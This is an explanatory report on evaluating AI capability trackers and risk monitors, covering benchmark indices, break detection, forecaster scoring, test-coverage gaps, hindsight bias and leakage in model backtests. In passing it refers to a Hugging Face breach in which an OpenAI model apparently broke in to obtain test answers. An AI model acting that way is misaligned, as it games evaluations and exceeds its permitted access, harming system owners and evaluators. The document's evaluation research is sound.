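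score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 would score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 would score 95% on the easy benchmark and 73% on the hard one. The second model scores 22 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark and 46 points higher on the hard one, but in the equation both differences come from the same 2-unit difference in capability.

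Nobody knows C, D or α, so a computer looks for the values that best fit the published scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The equation doesn't include the date, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

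### Looking for a bend in the line

To detect faster progress, Ho and colleagues keep only the frontier models, meaning the best available when they came out. They fit two straight lines that meet at a break date, which they select by computer. They count an acceleration if the second line is sufficiently steeper than the first, and their main threshold is a doubling of the slope.

They tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In a typical set-up, 600 models come out over ten years, and each is scored on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. The rate of progress doubles at the start of 2027, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months.

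Ho and colleagues also planted larger accelerations, fourfold and eightfold, but these were hardly any easier to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection 4.1 times slower on average.

The method's weakness is its false alarm rate. When the researchers planted no acceleration, it still flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If progress accelerated in one of every ten periods tested and the method caught every case, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that only 23% of its alerts were correct. Even at a 14% rate, fewer than half would be correct.

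Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof. Epoch AI's plain-language summary presents the method as a possible early warning system and includes the figure of two to three months, but omits the false alarms.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI has since applied the method to 149 real models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 were at the frontier. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

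A bent line fits these data better than a straight one, but the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line fit better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra complexity. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the acceleration and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. Using slightly different data, Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month as Epoch AI's estimate and an acceleration of 1.95 times.

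Neither ratio reaches 2, so a scorer using the doubling threshold would record no acceleration, while one using a threshold of 1.5 would record a clear case. As with alert thresholds, the scorer needs to choose this number before seeing the result.

The fit also depends on few models. Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the break, and four of those date from before 2023. Epoch AI warns that scores from that period are very uncertain, though it says that leaving them out would not change its conclusions much. Moving one frontier model by four months could also shift the estimated break. The December 2025 data list Gemini 1.5 Pro under 24 May 2024 with 132.3 points, four more than the previous record. In the September 2026 data, a similar score belongs to a version from September 2024, and the May version has only 127.2.

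The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared on 12 September 2024, after the interval for the break date had ended. Epoch AI still thinks these models explain much of the change. The fitting method could account for the mismatch in dates. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden step, so if the new models caused one, the fit would tend to place the bend too early.

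Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. The report compares eight trend shapes by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicts later results, mainly over the next six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

The delay in detection depends on this date. The first announcement seems to have come from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues report that METR's paper identified a possible speed-up in 2024, with the doubling time of the horizon falling from seven months to four. METR published its results on 19 March 2025.

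| Signal | Date | Delay from 8 April 2024 | Delay from 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 lands well above the old trend | 17 December 2024 | 253 days | 96 days |
| METR reports a possible speed-up | 19 March 2025 | 345 days | 188 days |
| Epoch AI reports a near doubling | December 2025 | About 20 months | About 15 months |

The alert in the first row is hypothetical. It comes from a simple rule that raises an alarm when a model is above the 90% prediction interval for the old trend. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, o1-mini fell just inside that interval and o1 was more than three points above its upper end. The rule's apparent success relies on data that nobody had in 2024, which a fair backtest would have to exclude.

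The 20-month delay was far longer than the two to three months in the simulation, mostly because nobody was running the method in 2024. Ho and colleagues published it only at the end of 2025. Counting the whole delay as a failure of break detection would be unfair, but 20 months is how long the public waited for Epoch AI's alert. The alert came after the faster trend had begun, so it was a late detection rather than an early warning.

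### Three measures that agreed and one that didn't

A scorer should be more confident in a jump that appears on several measures. Epoch AI's 2026 report tested four: the index itself, METR's time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems. Progress had sped up on the first three but not on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best.

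There are at least two possible reasons why WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration even if AI progress did speed up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that accelerated are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on tasks such as legal advice, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

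Three out of four is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the mathematics score draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock olympiad test, which are all in the index too. If those tests exaggerate recent progress, both measures will be wrong. METR's tasks are a better check because they are separate from the index.

### Benchmarks that suit the current models

A deeper objection is that the bend may come from the benchmarks rather than the models. A test on which every model scores 0% or 100% is useless for comparing them, so designers write tests that current models can partly solve. Once reasoning models were on the way, designers had good reason to write tests that need many steps of reasoning. The index then gives more weight to the skills at which the new models excel, so those models seem to leap ahead.

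The release dates fit this explanation uncomfortably well. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out after 8 April 2024, the estimated date of the break.

A wave of harder tests should not bend the line by itself, because the equation estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies do better on the benchmarks they choose to report. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones than on the others. That is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and it could be due to chance. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster.

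These replies help but don't settle the matter. The equation assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. If they don't, the models will usually still be ranked correctly, but the gaps between them may be wrong, and any acceleration is calculated from those gaps. METR also combines sets of shorter and longer tasks, so its measure could have a similar flaw. WeirdML V2 doesn't help decide the question either, because both sides can explain why a single benchmark outside the main focus of training showed no bend in its trend.

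The 2024 acceleration was probably real for mathematics and programming, where three measures suggest it and a plausible cause appeared at about the right time. It is much less certain that AI as a whole began to improve twice as fast. A better test would give models from both periods the same new tasks, written by people who had not looked at what either group of models does well.

### Judging a tracker by its own data

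Using the index to judge Epoch AI's own alerts would be pure incorporation bias, because the same bend in the line would count as both the alert and the outcome used to judge it.

One remedy is to split the benchmarks at random into two groups. The tracker issues alerts from the first group, and the scorer looks for jumps in the second. This removes errors that affect individual benchmarks, but if designers have moved towards reasoning tests, both groups will share that bias. A separate measure of the outcome, such as METR's time horizon or how models perform in real work, is therefore better.

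A frozen record matters here too, because Epoch AI keeps refitting the scale. Between the December 2025 and September 2026 data sets, the score of Meta's Llama 3-70B rose from 119.1 to 122.6, although the model was more than a year old. The top models' scores mostly changed by about a point, but that is almost a month of progress at the current rate.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. The model is a useful test of the trackers because they all had time to learn about the 2024 acceleration beforehand.

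Anthropic measured the model on its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's method, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article that estimates the scores from Anthropic's chart, gives about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and about 161 for Mythos Preview. This gain equals roughly half a year of progress in two months.

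Whether this was a jump depends on the measure and on where the break goes.

| Measure | Slope before | Slope after | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, break at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | No (1.86 times) |
| Anthropic's index, break at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 | Yes (4.28 times) |
| Public index | 14 points a year | No break reported | No |

In the second row, a single new model determines the slope after the break, so the slope is weak evidence of a trend. The public index doesn't include Mythos Preview. It includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. That model scored 162.5, almost exactly on the existing trend, which was then at 162.0. No model had beaten that score by mid-August, when the trend had reached 164.5.

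Even a gain of 8 points might not have broken the public trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, so an 8-point gain would have brought the score to 163.0. The 90% interval for early April extended to about 164 because other companies' models had also been improving. Mythos Preview was more surprising relative to Anthropic's earlier models than relative to the industry as a whole.

The obvious public signals gave no specific warning of the jump. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that on METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 was only slightly above trend at a 50% success rate, well within the margin of error, and on trend or slightly below at 80%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that its author, who had recently written about the future pace of AI, "completely failed to anticipate this".

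Some warnings were more general. Epoch AI had reported in December 2025 that progress was nearly twice as fast as before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from before the announcement, put the growth in time horizons at tenfold a year. A scorer who accepts any statement that progress is fast would give these trackers a lead time of almost four months or more, but one who requires a warning of a sudden jump by one model, or of a leap in hacking ability, would count a miss. The same choice between specific and generic warnings decided the scores for the Hugging Face breach.

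Some forecasts made after the announcement did not do well either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Anthropic's scores into a time horizon of about 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Globaia, an organisation that visualises global trends, gives METR's measured horizon for April 2026 as roughly 17 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be careful when converting a jump on one measure into a jump on another.

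The verdict on the jump has also changed over time. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was back on the old trend, and Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, according to the article. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled, according to Globaia's summary. METR used Anthropic's version of the index and included newer, unreleased models. A scorer would have called an alert about faster progress at Anthropic a false alarm in May, but probably correct in November.

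That sequence is a good reason to require a jump to last. A scorer might require, for example, that the next two frontier models also score above the old trend. The result would come later, but it would no longer depend on one unusual model.

### Forecasts that state a probability

Forecasting panels state how likely an event is, and sorting their forecasts into hits and misses discards much of that information. Suppose two forecasters consider ten possible jumps, of which four occur. The first gives each jump a 45% chance and the second gives each 2%. If the scorer treats anything below 50% as "no", both were right six times and wrong four times. But the first forecaster was much closer to the actual rate of 40%, and anyone who relied on the second would have been badly unprepared.

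The Brier score separates them. For each question, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second 0.38. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

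The best-known test of such forecasts for AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. Participants included superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, and experts in the relevant fields. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute scored the early results that year, including those for three other questions about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

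| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Hit-or-miss scoring would have rated the two groups equally, with four misses each, and hidden that the experts had consistently given the actual results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters had.

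The four questions are too narrow to show that experts are better at forecasting AI in general. All of them were about how fast language models would improve after 2022, so they are closer to one test than to four. A forecaster who expected fast progress for bad reasons would have done well on all of them. A fair test also needs milestones that did not arrive, because otherwise anyone who predicts that every milestone will arrive would score well.

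Simple extrapolation did rather better over a shorter period. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the index over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst moment to start, just before the first reasoning models, but the extrapolated trend was still only slightly too low. Any forecasting panel should have to beat a baseline like this one, since otherwise its forecasts add little to simple extrapolation.

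Forecasters also have to state a probability before anyone can score them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works out what would follow if time horizons doubled every month, but calls this unlikely without giving a number, so that forecast can't be scored. The article also puts "roughly even odds" on AI being able to automate all AI research before 2028. That can be scored, but a single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so judging the forecaster would take many more questions.

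### Tests that fall behind the models

A tracker can also miss a jump because it has no test that would reveal one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) give a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and define test sensitivity r(y) as how thoroughly evaluators test for danger at level y. An AI system's estimated danger is the highest level at which any test detects something.

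If a system has passed a danger threshold y* and now stands at level y, the probability that no test has revealed this is

P(missed) = exp(−total test sensitivity between y* and y)

The total is the area under r between the two levels, or the rate times the distance if the rate is constant. If the threshold is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the system has reached 10, and sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the total is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the chance of having missed the crossing is about 8%. With a sensitivity of 2, that chance is almost zero. If danger rises by one level per period, the average detection delay is about 1.5 periods at the lower sensitivity and 0.5 at the higher.

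Now suppose the evaluators have hardly any tests above level 6, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 from there on.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Total from 5 to 10 | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 41% |

The weaker set of tests now misses the crossing about two times in five. Moving the threshold into the poorly tested range raises the miss rate to more than 80%. Testing only the most dangerous levels doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators would see no rising trend and might conclude that the threshold was far away. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

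Competition could make such gaps more likely. If companies race to release models and cut testing time, Bova and colleagues expect investment in new tests to fall just as the models become more dangerous. The early tests would keep working for a while, so people might believe they understood the danger well until the models outgrew the tests.

The model leaves out false alarms by assuming that a test never detects a danger that isn't there. This is a large omission, because break detection often reported an acceleration in data without one. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that r(y) would be hard to estimate for any real set of tests.

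Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, brings the idea closer to real data by using METR's time horizons. In the simulations, evaluators who carry on as usual with a tight budget risk substantial delays. Bova recommends wider use of METR's method, which fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. Because the curve uses the results of all the tasks, it should depend less on whether the evaluators have a test at exactly the right level.

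Scorers should record what a tracker was able to test. If it missed a jump in hacking ability because it had no hard hacking tests, better statistics would not have helped. If the scorer uses the same incomplete tests as the gold standard, the jump will also be missing from the list of outcomes, and the tracker's failure to flag it will be scored as correct.

### Whether a jump is a risk outcome

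Benchmark scores can jump without harming anyone. Much of the faster progress in 2024 was in mathematics, which most people would welcome. Many serious harms also require no jump, including those from DeepNude and from the chatbot in the Belgian suicide case. A standard that relied on benchmarks would count warnings about either as false alarms.

Mythos is a stronger reason to count jumps. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how large companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. The White House set up a voluntary scheme in early June for sharing models before release. Less than two weeks later, it imposed its temporary ban on Mythos and also held back OpenAI's latest model. A jump that leads a government to intervene in this way is clearly significant, even if it has not yet caused a disaster.

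But the same ability made some systems safer. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A benchmark score would be the same whether attackers or defenders got the model first.

It seems best to treat a benchmark jump as an intermediate outcome. It is a fair test of capability trackers, which follow what models can do, but a poor test of incident databases. A jump is more informative when the benchmark measures a specific dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, than when it combines dozens of skills in one number. To show that a warning about risk was right, the scorer still needs to link the skill to an attack, an accident or a costly defence.

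How much delay is tolerable depends on that second link. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' notice may have been all that defenders needed to repair their software before others could use a model like Mythos against it. Vaccines, protective equipment and better disease surveillance take much longer to prepare. A tracker that recognised a jump in biological skills as slowly as METR and Epoch AI recognised the 2024 jump would therefore leave very little time to prepare them.

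## Hindsight bias and the choice among standards

Whichever standard a scorer uses, the person who lists the outcomes and reads the old alerts usually already knows what happened. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that knowing the outcome changes people's judgement without their noticing. The three standards differ in how vulnerable they are to this error, which is another reason to choose carefully among them.

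### Experiments on hindsight

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments. Students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

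Students who believed that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who knew no outcome. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, those who believed the reported outcome thought it more likely than those who knew no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students also judged the relevance of the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. One fact in the description was that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance 4.3 if they knew no outcome, 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

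People can learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. The judge could reasonably raise the estimate for the next war from 50% to 60%. But people can't return to their earlier view. When Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of students who did not know it, the rise was 8.7 points.

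People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A scorer therefore shouldn't ask a monitor's staff what they meant by an old alert.

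Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the bias on a decision about precautions, which is closer to what AI monitors are for. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates half an hour of evidence about a drawbridge in Duluth. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The rest heard it at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the planning group, 24% chose to hire an operator, while 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

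About half of the trial participants also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events could have turned out. Of these, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. With groups of about 25 people, the trial could have missed a reduction of 20 points, so this result alone doesn't show that warnings are useless. But *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found that the bias was no smaller in those that had tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) likewise concludes that warning people has no discernible effect on the bias, though helping them reconstruct what they once knew might reduce it.

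The bias is moderate in size. Guilbault and colleagues put the average effect at 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, the median person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. It called this small, and estimated that hindsight would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the conditions, and sometimes of nobody. Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions, so studies of real events are probably a better guide for scorers.

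Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Both failed studies included measures of depressive symptoms and they may overlap, so they may not be independent. The bias is probably real, but a scorer can't take an adjustment of 10.8 points from the 1975 paper and apply it to a monitor.

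### Judging a warning by its result

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision by its result, even when the person judging knows exactly what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, who understood that they had all the information available to the person deciding. The students still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. One of the five experiments had 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

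Suppose two monitors warn of different kinds of cyberattack, each giving a probability of 30% on equally good evidence, and only one of the attacks happens. A reader with hindsight bias will think the evidence for that attack was stronger all along. A reader with outcome bias may agree that the evidence was equal but still think the monitor that warned of the attack that happened is better.

Hiding the outcome from the people who read the alerts prevents hindsight bias. Outcome bias is harder to avoid because scoring a monitor means judging it by results, and the main protection is to judge many alerts together. A single 30% warning that comes true is weak evidence about a monitor, but if 30 out of 100 such warnings come true, its probabilities are probably sound. An outcome does give some information about the earlier risk, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review,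 criticises courts for not considering that information systematically.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his later work on the subject, Fischhoff says that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. After the Japanese attack in 1941, people blamed the American naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing the warning signs. Wohlstetter found that the signs existed but were buried in noise, the irrelevant and misleading reports that arrived with them. She wrote that a signal has several conflicting meanings before the event but is "always crystal clear" afterwards, because everyone can then see which disaster it pointed to.

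Hindsight bias also affects a monitor's readers. Anyone who looks back after the Hugging Face breach will focus on the 11 incidents that the AI Incident Database's editor grouped under AI agents and cybersecurity in the batch from May to July 2026. In early July, a reader had no obvious reason to pay more attention to those incidents than to the larger group about scams. This is also why a filing category should not be treated as an alert.

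Wohlstetter also thought that no method would provide certainty, so planners should make plans that work without it. A miss therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor is incompetent. If the public evidence before an event was truly ambiguous, even the best possible monitor would have missed some events of that kind, so a fair score compares the monitor with others that had the same evidence.

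### Where hindsight enters an evaluation

Hindsight can distort the list of outcomes that monitors are scored against. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined test questions that researchers wrote from news reports after the events. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set were similarly specific. News reports also rarely cover what didn't happen. If a scorer words an outcome as narrowly as "an OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face to find test answers", every monitor will fail, and if the scorer picks outcomes that resemble a monitor's remembered alerts, that monitor will look excellent.

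Hindsight also affects how people read old alerts. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant, and a scorer who knows that a theme became important may likewise find a warning in a vague sentence. The invented monitor from the two-by-two table flagged 7 of 10 significant themes and 14 of 50 insignificant ones. A scorer rereading its record could find a passable warning for two of the three misses and decide that four of the 14 false alarms were too vague to count, which would change only six of the 60 verdicts.

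| Invented monitor | Original reading | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 28% | 20% |
| Precision | 33% | 47% |

Each of the six changes might seem reasonable on its own, but they all favour the monitor, so together they make a decent monitor look outstanding.

Finally, scorers can choose thresholds and matching rules after seeing the results. If a scorer tries five rules on the same ten outcomes, and the monitor's true sensitivity is 50% under each, the best of the five results will average about 68%, assuming the results are independent. Real matching rules overlap, so the bias would be smaller, but it is always upward. This can happen without bad faith, since a scorer who knows the outcomes may sincerely believe that the most flattering rule is the most sensible.

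### Language models trained on the outcome

Language models can read far more alerts than people can, and several studies of AI incidents have used them to judge matches. A scorer might also test an automated monitor by running it on old news. In both cases, the model may have learned the outcome during training.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the answers became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (the dates their training data end), and the rest after the latest. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap, but only a third of it for politics and geopolitics, which get heavy news coverage.

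Checking the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that models trained specifically for reasoning avoided any reference to later events 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than other models. Yet their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 points on the Brier score compared with 0.067. A model's explanation can therefore leave out later events even when knowledge of the outcome has influenced its answer.

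Memorised answers may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after training, so none could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model legitimately knowing more about the period near its cutoff, and they prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this from memorisation. Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, and the one trained past that date scored much better (0.136 against 0.204). But that model would also have had more recent background knowledge, so the 52% probably reflects both memorised answers and background knowledge.

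Even a faint memory can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge pulls a forecast part of the way towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full memory), and the outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. The leak reduces the Brier score by a share w(2 − w). Suppose a model without the leak would have given the Hugging Face breach a 20% chance, for a Brier score of 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5), it rises to 60% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.16.

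By the same reasoning, leakage matters most for outcomes that surprised people and then received heavy coverage. Many of the incidents that a scorer would most like to use to test a monitor fit that description. But when Zhang and Stadie looked for leakage in real leading models, they found only one clear case near a training cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models whose simple before-and-after scores had looked suspicious. They conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have a sound reference for comparison, such as a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

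A date alone can prompt a model to draw on what it remembers. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data, with the true date, a false date or no date, and asked for market predictions. With the true date, many models were more pessimistic about months that preceded or fell within a crisis. With a false date, their pessimism matched the date rather than the data. Both effects were significant in all six models from 2026 and in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. Removing dates from the alerts should therefore help, although a model may still guess the period from the content.

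The published training cutoff is an unreliable guide to how recent a model's information is. Jia found that a model's recall could stop as much as eight months before the cutoff its developer stated. Paleka and colleagues found signs of the opposite error when one model described a meeting from just after its stated cutoff. They point out that the release date is the only strict limit, provided that nobody later updates the model or its instructions. To judge alerts about chatbots and self-harm without any risk that the model had information about the Garcia suit, a scorer would need a model released before October 2024. Such a model would be much worse at reading than a current one.

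Researchers have proposed other safeguards. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how well a model recalls an outcome without seeing the relevant text, then checks whether its forecasts rely on that recall. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's rationale into separate claims, checks when each became known and makes the model try again using only the permitted claims. That should catch careless leaks, but Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on the stated rationale alone. All this research is about forecasts, so we still don't know how much leakage changes verdicts on whether an alert matches an outcome.

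### A protocol against hindsight

Since warnings and good intentions do so little, the safest course is to keep each piece of knowledge away from the people it could mislead. A scorer could proceed in this order:

1. Save the monitor's record as it stood on the chosen date.
2. Publish the main standard, the matching rule, the time limit and the thresholds before anyone compares alerts with outcomes.
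3. Have people who haven't read the alerts list the outcomes, and add decoys, which are plausible themes that came to nothing.
4. Give the mixed list to two raters who don't know which themes are decoys, and have them search the saved record for each one.
5. Keep back a later period, and score it only once, after settling every rule on the earlier one.

Saving the record takes almost no effort if someone does it at the time, but reconstructing an old one later can be impossible. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute still ranked high because the search engine's ranking reflected their later importance. They also note that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002 and that many data services no longer show the original figures. Jia avoided such errors by using archived economic data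 as the authorities had published them each month, which shows that frozen records are practical where an archive exists.

The evidence that fixing the rules in advance works is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 studies that had a plan registered beforehand with 193 similar studies that did not. The registered studies were larger, but they did not report statistically significant results less often or find smaller effects, so registration doesn't seem to have prevented researchers from searching their data for favorable results. Many of the registered studies also departed from their plans. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 survey of 351 researchers presenting posters. Those who had registered their plans found their results just as unsurprising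 as the others did.

A public plan is still worth having, mainly because it lets outsiders see what the scorer changed. Jia published a digital fingerprint that would no longer match the plan if anyone altered a character of it, and disclosed later corrections. A public plan does leave the scorer less flexibility, because if a rule turns out to be plainly bad, the scorer has to report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

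Finding a separate team to compile the outcome list is harder, because people who know enough about AI to do it probably already read the monitors. Lawyers, insurers or safety engineers from other industries could compile much of the list from official sources. The drug safety researchers came close to this by using written rules to draw their outcomes from label changes. No one seems to have measured how much a separate team reduces bias, but it removes the opportunity to choose outcomes that suit the alerts.

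Decoys work only if they resemble the real outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the questions in one news-based set correctly, because the wording revealed the answers. A scorer can run the same check on the list of themes and rewrite the list if a program can pick out the decoys. If two raters each spent half an hour on each of the 40 themes (10 outcomes and 30 decoys), the rating would take 40 hours in total.

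The best argument for blind raters, though indirect, is that people can't ignore an outcome they know, so the remaining option is not to tell them. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that juries find liability less often when courts split a trial into parts, which delays some of the evidence. Blinding will fail for famous cases such as the Hugging Face breach, which most people who could judge an alert about AI agents have heard of. The scorer can ask the raters afterwards which themes they think came true, and report separately on the themes that most raters recognised.

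A scorer could also measure hindsight directly, by copying Fischhoff's design. Two groups of raters would judge the same pairs of alerts and themes, but one group would read that the theme had become important and the other that it had not. Any difference in how often they accepted a match would be due to what they had read. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take nearly 400 judgements in each group, which is a lot for one evaluation but feasible if the results are used for several monitors. The scorer would have to tell the raters afterwards which statements were false.

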